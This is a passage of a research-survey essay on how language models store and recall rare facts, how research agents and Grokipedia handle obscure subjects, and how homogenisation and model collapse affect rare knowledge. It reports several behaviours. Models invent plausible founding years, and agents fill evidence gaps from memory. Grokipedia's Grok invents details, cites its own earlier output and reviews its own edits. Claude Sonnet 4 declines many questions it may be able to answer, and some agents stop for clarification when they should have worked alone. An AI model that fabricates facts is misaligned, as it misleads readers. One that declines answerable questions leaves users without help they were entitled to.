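The University of Science and Technology of China hosts an annual hacking contest called Hackergame, whose challenges have eccentric Chinese titles. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave false titles for its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real titles from 2023. Li had used the contest for years as an informal test of new models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turns the idea into 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity.

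Li designed the questions so that reasoning could not replace memory. If a model knows only that an institution was founded in the last 500 years or so, it needs about nine bits of information to identify the year, since nine yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities can single out one year among 512. A model can answer a few of those questions by reasoning, because a computer-hacking contest such as Hackergame can't be older than computers. But reasoning can't settle whether Hackergame began in 2013 or 2014. Somebody has to have written the year down, and a model without search has to have stored it.

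Vigen needed facts of this kind even to deduce that the thrift store had nothing to do with the footbridge. A model could have deduced this from memory only if it had stored the dates.

Li cites laboratory estimates that models can store two to four bits per parameter, so a founding year, at nine bits, needs only a handful of parameters. Learning the year is harder than storing it. Li also cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

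In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of earlier research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain why repetition matters. A single mention changes a model's weights only slightly, and later documents can undo that change. Training also rewards predicting what is typical, so a model can do well on average by predicting that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, without learning anything about that person. Training can also break an unusual name into many fragments, which makes the name harder to learn as a unit.

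### How obscurity and size affect the answers

Most of Li's harder questions ask for facts such as founding years, or for a computer scientist's subfield and one real item connected with their work, such as a paper or a co-author. Li used six models of increasing strength to sort the questions into seven tiers. A question is in the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model could answer it and the third could not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six models got wrong.

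In the revised paper, Li reports results for 201 models. Among 93 open models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The gain was about 30 points in the fourth tier but only about 2 in the seventh. So far, making models larger has helped most with moderately obscure facts.

The best models answered 22–28% of the seventh-tier questions correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The scores are low partly because of how Li chose the questions, so they don't show what share of all obscure facts the models know.

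The questions about researchers give a better sense of how obscure a subject has to be before models fail. Even an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify computer scientists with 10–50 citations. On average, the 140 models tested, many of them small, recognized 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000.

Newer models did not know significantly more rare facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month. This is too little to distinguish from no change, though the margin of error allows for a gain of about four points a year. By contrast, better training raised scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, by about two points a month at a fixed size.

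Li says the first version of the paper took about four days to produce with AI agents and had no outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran its analysis and flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about researchers, which were flagged because several people shared the name. After they removed the flagged questions and corrected the scoring, the estimated size of GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted that the method could not reliably determine the size of a model when that size is undisclosed. But the lack of improvement over time held in every check Sturb and LawrenceC tried, and Li found it again after removing 89 questions.

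The newest models in Li's revised results date from the first half of 2026. They include GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6% overall, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.5%. Companies have since released stronger models, so today's best scores may well be higher. The relation between size and knowledge has held for nearly three years of releases, so it is a better guide than any one model's score.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

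Calderon and colleagues conclude that models already store most facts and that future improvement may depend less on making them bigger. Li concludes that storing more facts still requires bigger models. The difference in their samples explains much of this disagreement.

Model size also mattered in Calderon and colleagues' results. The smallest Google Gemma 3 model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the Wikipedia facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. The very largest models have stored almost all of these facts, so most of their remaining errors are failures of recall. Li's questions also cover people and institutions that far fewer documents mention, and even large models still have a lot to learn about these.

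The studies also measure different things. Li asks each question without a helpful passage, so a fact that a model has stored but can't recall counts as a failure. Some of the failures in the sixth tier are probably of this sort, because the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of that tier without thinking and 46.4% with it. But thinking didn't help on average in the seventh tier. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking rarely recovers facts a model hasn't encoded, so the models probably haven't stored most of the facts in that tier.

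That inference is indirect. A more direct test would be to give models the text of a web page about a little-cited researcher up to just before the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Testers would also need to know that the page was in the training data, which is possible only for models with public training data, such as OLMo 2.

If a model has stored a fact but can't recall it, its developers can fix the problem without any new writing, so an article that only repeats what Wikipedia says may lose value as recall improves. But if the fact is missing, a model working from memory can't supply it until developers train it on a document that contains it. Better recall therefore can't replace the first clear account of an undocumented subject.

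### Why fame is a poor guide

A well-known subject can still have facts that hardly anyone writes about. For prominent entities in Li's sample, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, few of which say when it opened. Models recalled bridges' opening years less often than the bridges' prominence would predict. They did better than expected on academic journals, whose names appear in every reference to one of their articles. The bridge result rests on only 20 questions, but it fits what Kandpal and colleagues found about documents that mention only one item of a pair.

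News coverage could have a similar effect on what models learn about the footbridge that Vigen researched. Several outlets repeated its nickname and the story of the Catholic school. A model trained on that coverage might learn both without learning that surveyors had stamped the site plan in October 1955.

Citation counts and a related measure of academic output explained only about 35% of the variation in which researchers models recognised. Models were especially likely to recognise people whose names were attached to a widely used tool. Li also found that, after allowing for citations, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since Li's analysis covered all 345 researchers, including those with ambiguous names. Still, a specialist's work could be well represented in the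 training data without the model connecting it to the right person.

### When the model has no answer

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can decline to respond or make something up, and which it does depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In Li's three hardest tiers, Google's small Gemma models gave wrong answers to 89–97% of the questions they didn't get right, and declined to answer the rest. For Anthropic's Claude models, the average was 11%. On such questions, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 almost always made up an answer, while the smallest GPT-5 models almost always declined.

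Caution can make a model seem to know less than it does. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. Li's scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Li suspects that the newer model still knew many of the facts it declined to give, but the test can't confirm this.

Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of the questions about years, but to fewer than 1% of those about capital cities. A wrong founding year can look plausible, and a reader who knows little about the subject has no reason to doubt it.

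Asking a model to check its own answer is less useful on rare subjects. Ye and colleagues asked the largest OLMo 2 model whether its answers were correct. Its judgments were right 92% of the time for things named often in its training text, but only 67% of the time for things named once, where guessing would give 50%. A human account with clear sources is therefore a valuable check, even for a reader who asks a model first.

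### What one more document adds

The relation between documents and accuracy makes it possible to estimate how much a single new page might teach a model. As an illustration, suppose that accuracy rises by 10 percentage points whenever the number of relevant documents grows tenfold. This is about the average slope that Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM between 10 and 10,000 documents. If there are already n documents, one more adds this many percentage points:

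10 × log₁₀((n + 1) / n)

When there are 10 documents on a subject, one more adds about 0.41 points, or roughly four more correct answers per thousand questions of this kind. That is roughly 950 times as much as one more document adds when there are already 10,000 (about 0.00043 points). At that level, the same improvement would take another 1,000 documents.

This is only a rough calculation. The slope comes from one model released in 2022, and current models may have a very different one. The slope is also an average over many questions, so a model might learn a subject completely from a particular page or learn nothing from it. Kandpal and colleagues removed all the documents behind a question at once and did not test the effect of adding one. Their count can also include several copies of the same report, and a model may learn less from those than from independent accounts.

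The formula doesn't work for a subject with no documents, because it would divide by zero. Kandpal and colleagues left out questions about such subjects, assuming that a count of zero was usually a software error. The calculation therefore doesn't cover the most interesting case for a niche writer, which is the first page anyone has written about a subject.

The curve also leaves out how often people ask about each subject. Its steep early part supports the argument that specialists should write for machine readers. But if people asked about the well-covered subject 950 times as often as the rarely documented one, an extra document on either would produce the same number of additional correct answers.

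## What models can write when they search

Training on one more page about a rare subject barely changes a model's weights, but a model that finds the page in a search can use all of it. AI companies now offer research agents, programs in which a language model searches many times, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. These reports can run to several thousand words on almost any subject. Their usefulness depends on what sources were available and how the model used them.

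### How a research agent works

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent that can search, open a page or stop. Suppose someone asks it why Minnesota built the footbridge that Vigen investigated. The model writes a query, and a search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The model chooses a page, and the program fetches the text. After reading it, the model might search again for the name of the school or a former mayor. Once it stops searching, it writes a report from the pages it collected and cites sources for its claims.

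A model's search can go wrong at every step. The model may rely on extracts in the search results without opening the pages, or stop before it has enough evidence. Some pages block automated visitors. When sources conflict, the model may follow whichever it found first. If it lacks evidence for a section the user requested, it may fill the gaps from memory.

That last error is a particular risk when little has been written about a subject. When Vigen began, a search for the number on the bridge's plaque returned nothing. An agent that gets no results should report that, but asking it for a full section on the bridge's origins makes it more likely to guess.

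The same search today would find several news stories that are all based on Vigen's post. Suppose two people research a date independently, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. Both will be wrong only 1% of the time, and even then they will rarely give the same wrong date. If the second person copied the first, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance of error is still 10%. An agent can tell these cases apart only by tracing each account to its source.

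If only one page covers a subject, the agent has nothing to compare it with. Thomas Germain published a page about a hot dog contest he had invented, and AI tools repeated its claims. Even a perfectly accurate account of his page would have misinformed everyone who asked.

### How much of a subject agents cover

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a subject an agent's report covers. They chose two detailed Wikipedia articles in each of 24 fields and followed links up to three steps from each, producing a branching map of related facts. For each task, a model picked ten branches and wrote a broad research question about them. It also turned each link into a check on whether the report covered the relationship between the two linked subjects. Each of the 144 questions has about 300 checks, and the agents see only the question.

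Breadth measures how well a report covers the ten branches, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts. Each report's overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, which penalises lopsided reports. A report with 25% breadth and 81% depth scores 45%, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

Claude Opus 5 did best of the 16 agents, scoring 53% for breadth, 62% for depth and 57% overall. Its reports lost points for leaving out facts on a hidden list, some of which a good report could reasonably omit, so the overall score doesn't mean that 43% of what it wrote was wrong. The score also depends heavily on the list. When Huang and colleagues had a different model rebuild the test for ten cases, Claude's average on those cases fell from 57% to 40%.

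The agents' average coverage was 54% in software development and 29% in industrial subjects. Each field had only two starting articles, which is too few to show that the gap arises because less has been written about industrial subjects. Every fact on the list also came from Wikipedia, so the agents missed things that people had written down somewhere very accessible.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing expert reports. Specialists turned 50 difficult exam questions from 13 fields into report assignments and listed what a competent answer should contain. A model graded the reports on 101 points, using those lists as a guide, and separate software checked claims against the pages they cited. Agents did better in AI, engineering and psychology than in history and physics, and tended to rely on few references. The lower scores in history might be because much historical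 evidence is still only on paper, but that wouldn't explain physics, which has plenty of published research. With about four assignments per field, the choice of questions may have affected the scores more than the field did.

Search improved the facts and slightly hurt the analysis. Claude Opus 4.5's score for the integrity of its information rose from 2.3 out of 10 without search to 6.9 with it, partly because a model that hasn't searched has little to cite. Its score for sound analysis fell from 5.7 to 5.1. Han and colleagues suggest that a large amount of outside material can make a report's argument less clear. These models date from late 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current agents write.

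Newer agents still left gaps in more ordinary research. In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 203 tasks on topics such as company research, government policy and everyday facts. Experts wrote the requirements for each report and weighted them by importance. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63%. Some runs failed because the agent stopped to ask for clarification when it should have worked alone, and others because it used evidence from outside the period the task specified.

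### Finding sources and representing them

An agent may write a bad report because it never found the right sources or because it found them and misrepresented them. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) separated these failures using 63 recent research papers. Chaganti turned each paper's title and abstract into a question and treated the works cited in the paper as the right sources for the answer. The model searched for sources among 1,062 documents in one condition and was given the right ones in the other. Chaganti also varied how much of each source the model saw, from 400 to 1,500 characters.

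Seeing more of each source made the model's citations more accurate. With 400-character excerpts, the sources supported 45% of the claims the model cited them for when the model searched for papers itself, and 37% when it was given the right papers. With 1,500-character excerpts, the figure was 58% in both conditions. The longer excerpts did not help the model find the right papers. It cited about 40% of them when it searched and 60% when it was given them.

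Chaganti used a model small enough to run on a laptop, so a leading agent would probably do much better. Another model judged whether each source supported its claim. Even so, the distinction between finding a source and reporting it correctly is useful for niche subjects. An agent can find the only good page on a subject and still get it wrong, and even a perfect search can't help if nobody has written that page.

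Someone writing on a niche subject would most like to know how the number of independent sources affects an agent's reports, but none of these four tests varies that number. Huang and colleagues ran some agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. With the same set-up, a tester could choose a well-covered subject, delete its documents a few at a time, and record when the agent's reports begin to lose facts and when the agent begins to invent them. Leaving several copies of one account would show whether agents mistake repetition for confirmation. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar test on training text by deleting the documents relevant to their questions.

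### Grokipedia at launch

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, and "add, modify and delete".

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. They found that 56% carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia. They then cut the articles from both sites into short passages, used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. The average similarity was 90% for articles with the notice and 77% for the others. Triedman also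 works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though the two did this study independently.

These percentages do not count matching words, and even unrelated articles score well above zero on such measures. In a comparison by the marketing firm Ahrefs (Law, 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*), pairs of articles on the same subject averaged 79% and mismatched pairs about 62%. The two teams may have used different models, so 62% is only a rough baseline for the 77%. Some copying was obvious without any measure, as in an entry on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996" without credit.

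Grokipedia's articles had almost twice as many citations as the matching Wikipedia articles, but the citations were of lower quality. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's, while sources they rate as generally reliable made up 7.7% and 12.7%. The ratings reflect one community's standards and leave most citations unrated.

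About a thousand citations in Grokipedia led to conversations with Grok itself. In one, a user had asked Grok to dig up dirt on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The reply ended by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative", and a claim from that reply appeared near the top of his Grokipedia article. The claim looks sourced to a reader, but the model is citing its own earlier output.

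Grok wrote most freely on subjects that people had already written about the most. At launch, Grokipedia had only about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects drew 69% of that site's page views. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had mostly adapted Wikipedia's short, undeveloped articles and rewritten its best ones. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), a separate comparison of articles on politics and conspiracy theories, reports that more prominent topics were rewritten more, though the underlying account of who did what stayed much the same. xAI may have intended this pattern, so it doesn't show that Grok would have failed on obscure subjects.

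### How Grokipedia has changed

Grokipedia had grown to more than 6 million articles by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They found signs of a mass rewrite on March 14, followed by a freeze from April 24. During the freeze, the SpaceX article did not mention that the company had gone public. Millions of minor pages had no recorded visits, so few people could have noticed mistakes in them.

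*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compares 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles with their Grokipedia versions, collected in September 2026. It reports that newer Grokipedia versions appear to depend less directly on Wikipedia's text. Grokipedia's articles were longer, averaging about 11,800 words to Wikipedia's 10,200, but had fewer citations, 258 to 337. The share of citations to academic sources was about 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia, while the share to posts and other material by private individuals was nearly five times as large on Grokipedia.

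In Law's random sample from early 2026, Grokipedia pages still had more external links than Wikipedia's, 68 to 40. A comparison limited to Wikipedia's most revised articles doesn't show that Grokipedia has lost citations since its launch, because editors have spent years adding sources to those articles, while the launch study covered almost everything.

Grokipedia's size alone doesn't show how many of its subjects Wikipedia lacks. Researchers have mostly compared articles that exist on both sites, which leaves out the subjects that only Grokipedia covers. There is better evidence that it adds details to subjects that both cover. In Adair (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, examines his own entries and credits Grok with finding "tidbits in the far corners of the internet" and adding context that Wikipedia often lacks.

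Adair also found that one article had merged him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other article, which was about him, had 5,600 words and 32 errors. He judged that seven of the errors were inventions, including an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors, though he thought it emphasised some of the wrong things. Adair could spot the false award at once because he knew he hadn't won it. An agent would have had to infer this from the absence of any record.

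Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, who has an obvious interest in the matter, argues that AI errors are more common on niche topics, according to Bloomberg (2026). Li's tests support this claim when models answer from memory, but the comparisons of the two encyclopedias don't measure whether errors increase as subjects become more obscure.

People can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, and Grok reviews them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions. A model that reviews its own suggestions may catch a misread source, but it won't add what somebody like Adair remembers.

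### Do models only recombine human writing?

Mathematics now provides a strong counterexample to a common defence of human writing, that models can only rearrange what people have already written. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had tried to prove a statement called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

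For a grid with 20 rows, the definitions of the determinant and the permanent each combine more than two quintillion products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that their models had written, along with versions for the proof-checking program Lean, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

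Nobody had published a proof before, so the models' proofs are original analysis rather than restatements. The models did start from definitions and methods that people had developed, but if that makes a proof mere recombination, then nearly all human mathematics is recombination too.

Models' successes with formal proofs are weaker evidence about other kinds of writing. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so a developer can reward a model for correct proofs and discard the failures. No program can do the same for an explanation of why a town declined or why a novel works. In Han and colleagues' tests, the models' analysis scored between 4.4 and 6.2 out of 10 for soundness, and those scores came from another model.

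A model can also make new judgements that aren't improvements. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. On both sites, biographies of more conservative politicians seemed to have more conservative authors, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's articles therefore do more than rearrange existing material, since they put a different slant on the same lives. But readers learn nothing new about a politician from a biography that leans further toward that politician's own side.

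### Facts that nobody has written down

A model could prove VP ≠ VNP from definitions, without learning anything new about the world, but it can't derive the history of a footbridge that way. The story that mothers from the Catholic school lobbied for Vigen's bridge in the 1950s rests on one person's memory. If the same papers would have survived whether or not the mothers lobbied, neither a model nor a historian could tell from those papers what happened, however well they reasoned, and someone would have to ask a person who was there.

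This limit still leaves models a lot to find, because the record contains a great deal that nobody has noticed. The newspaper report that settled the bridge's origin was searchable all along. An agent that kept searching could find many such reports, and where the evidence exists but nobody has put it together, it could do much of what an amateur historian does.

Agents can also collect new facts about anything a computer can reach. If the few people who maintain the manual for an obscure program stop, an agent could install each new version, try every command and record what happens. Its first-hand notes might be more complete than the old manual. AI agents helped produce Li's study of rare facts, which added new measurements of what models know, although some of its questions were faulty.

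Mehdizadeh and colleagues used a model to sort nearly 600,000 encyclopedia citations into eight types, which few people would do by hand. A second model classified a sample of 400 and agreed with the first on 82%. Two people then checked 200 of these. They agreed with each other on 90% of the citations where the models agreed, but on only 30% of those where the models disagreed. When the models agreed and the people also agreed with each other, the first model's answer matched theirs on all but one citation. The model was reliable when the categories were clear, and many of the citations that the models disagreed on were also hard for people to classify. The researchers still chose the questions and settled the categories.

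Personal experience is harder to replace. An agent can gather accounts from people who waived a house inspection, but a first-person account of looking into its own sewer line would be fiction. Interviews fall in between. With an email account and a list of former pupils, an agent could cheaply write to hundreds of them, and might gather more memories of the footbridge than Vigen did. The knowledge would still come from the pupils, even if none of them wrote more than a short reply. The agent would also have to ask in time, since the people who had signed the bridge's drawings were dead before Vigen looked for them.

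## Whether model-written text becomes more alike

If an agent collected memories of Vigen's footbridge from hundreds of former pupils, it would still have to choose which ones to include and how to arrange them. One agent's choices would do little harm, but if the same few models wrote most accounts of most subjects, readers might keep seeing the same examples and explanations. Researchers call it homogenisation when texts written by the same models, or with their help, grow more alike.

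Another worry is that models trained on such text will get worse. This is a separate problem, because texts can be very alike even if no model trains on them, and inaccurate training text can damage a model even if it is varied.

### How alike the answers are

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a model (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, 2024). Readers rated these writers' stories higher than stories written without the model's ideas, but the stories were also more similar to each other.

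Later studies had the models do the writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Much as Triedman and Mantzarlis did for encyclopedia articles, they measured how similar the answers were in meaning. They used cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for answers that mean the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

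Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1–0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be fairly similar, since they share a topic and a form. From the original study's data, they picked pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

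About 90% of the original study's metaphors for time involved a river, but people have been comparing time to a river since at least Heraclitus. The models may be narrower than people or may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of what they received, so they didn't use the answers.

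In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) solved this problem with an existing collection of volunteers' answers. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and gave each request 50 times to 23 openly available models.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
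| Different people | 0.657 |

No person answered the same request 50 times, so the fair comparison is between texts by different models and texts by different people. The models' texts were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, perhaps partly because the smallest models sometimes wrote gibberish outside English, which would make their texts less similar to the others.

The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's, which could affect the scores. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers hardly changed. The gap also appeared when they counted shared four-character strings instead of comparing meanings. But they ran these checks only on repeated answers from one model, so length might still explain some of the smaller gap between different models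 and different people.

Users can reduce the repetition a little by rewording their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings, including one that asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

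### What models mention without prompting

For nonfiction, whether two answers contain different information matters more than whether they sound alike. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) gave ten models requests such as writing a short story about a well-known chemist. In ten attempts at a request, the models named only two to four different people on average. Together, the models' answers covered 2% to 24% of the people on the matching Wikipedia list, depending on the profession. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave Euclid's proof every time, although at least 200 proofs exist.

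Every model named more people when the researchers asked for alternatives or for several answers at once. Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they can't recall. Here the models could often produce other names, but Einstein was already a good answer to a request for a famous physicist. An article about a minor chemist can therefore be valuable even if a model already stores every fact in it, because the article introduces readers to someone they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

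A study of change over time gives a more hopeful picture. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and calculated a score that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims in group i. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the model's output and the others for 1% each, the model scores about 1.2.

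Scores rose in most model families between late 2022 and 2025, which counts against the idea that models' answers must grow narrower as AI text spreads. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, at 2,621. The first 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, so a reader who went through those pages would still have found a wider range of claims. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so some of the variety could be error.

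Retrieval added about 650 points to an average of roughly 940, and it helped most with topics from countries where the search results were varied. This suggests that retrieval would add little variety on a thinly covered subject, where a search may return five retellings of one story. Wright and colleagues didn't test such subjects, because they chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article.

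### How a rare fact disappears

In model collapse, rare content can start to disappear by chance alone. Suppose a web has 1,000 pages, one of which says that a footbridge served a Catholic school. A model trained on these pages writes 1,000 new ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the school, the same rate as in the original pages. The chance that none of the new pages mentions it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, which trains only on the new pages, can't learn about the school from them.

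If the school drops out, it can't come back, because no later model sees the original page. If two pages happen to mention it, the next model will mention it twice as often. Repeating this process gives the following chances that a fact has vanished:

| Pages with the fact at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% | 42% |
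| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The models in this example have no bias against rare facts. After ten rounds, a fact that starts on one page still appears on one page on average, but most such facts have disappeared and the rest appear on about six pages each. The last model would therefore omit most rare facts and repeat a few of them too often.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed something similar in a real but small language model, with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, was 34 after training on the original text and rose by 20–28 points in later generations. When they mixed a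 random 10% of the original text into each round, the damage was minor.

The first version of this experiment is a harsh test because it trains each model only on the output of the one before, which AI companies don't do. The researchers also generated text with a method that searches for likely continuations, so unusual wording would disappear faster than by chance alone.

### Keeping human text in the mix

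If each model's pages are added to the original 1,000 instead of replacing them, the page about the school stays in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued for accumulating data this way in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that researchers have since proved, for many simpler kinds of model, that mixing in human data limits the damage.

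Keeping only a sample of the original pages protects a rare fact less well than keeping them all. If each training set includes a random tenth of those pages, the page about the school has a one-in-ten chance of being in any particular set. The fact can come back after it disappears, but many models will be trained without the page.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that even a small share of synthetic data does lasting harm, because past a certain point, adding more of the same mixture stops helping. More data normally makes a model more accurate, but if a tenth of the pages repeat the same mistake about a bridge's opening year, ten times as many pages will contain ten times as many copies of the mistake. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same limit in a simple statistical model, but also finds a two-stage training method that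 avoids it. Another theoretical paper, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

These results conflict less than one would expect from the papers' titles. Some researchers ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, and others ask whether errors stop shrinking as data is added. A model's errors could stay limited across generations and still stop shrinking with more data. None of the proofs establishes a safe percentage of synthetic text for a commercial language model.

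In small experiments with mixed text, the decline has been gradual. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes training a model with 237 million parameters on mixtures of human and synthetic text. The model's average score on six tests was 33.6 when a quarter of the text was synthetic and 32.7 when all of it was. A model could lose many rare facts while its scores on general tests stayed this steady.

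The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes model-rephrased web pages from model-written textbooks. A careful rephrasing of Vigen's post would keep the school and the former pupil's memories, while a generated textbook on American highways would probably have neither.

Future training data will mix human and AI-generated text, as Baumann and colleagues expect. In a sample of more than 5 million web pages, the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Some of those pages also contain human writing, so this figure is not the share of all web text that is AI-generated.

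### Why rare subjects suffer first

A fact on 100 pages can survive chance losses that would erase a fact on one page. The research review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that model performance on rare entities deteriorates early. Developers may not notice at first, because few test questions concern any one rare subject.

Generated text can also overwhelm human writing more easily on rare subjects. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper about communities whose languages have little written text, adds that filters may worsen the problem by removing unusual but authentic language that they misclassify as machine text. It predicts that models will become narrow rather than incoherent, handling common patterns well but losing less common ones.

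AI text may be growing fastest where niche writing is often found. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that it is most common, and has increased most quickly, on pages in the least connected parts of the web, which would include a specialist's site with few incoming links. But the study sorted pages by their links, domains and languages, so it doesn't show how much of the writing on any niche subject is AI-generated.

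Counting pages might not reveal the damage either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained small image generators on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, with some noise added to the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the pictures of bags and caused the classifier to label pictures of other things as bags.

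Experiments on tiny sets of images are weak evidence about language models, but text could go wrong in a similar way. The web might have a growing number of pages about the "Bloomfield Bridge" while fewer mention the site survey of October 1955.

A model that searches the web can still find such details in Vigen's post, so the original page becomes more valuable as a source, even though retellings are common. If the page goes offline and nobody has archived it, these details could be lost permanently.

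### Rare phrases in best-selling books

Model-written text can also resemble books that already exist. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for rare expressions in self-published genre fiction as part of *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a study mainly about sales. They defined a rare expression as a run of at least five words that appears in no more than five Google Books volumes, not counting the book under test, and nowhere in a web snapshot of 4.7 trillion tokens. One of their examples is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

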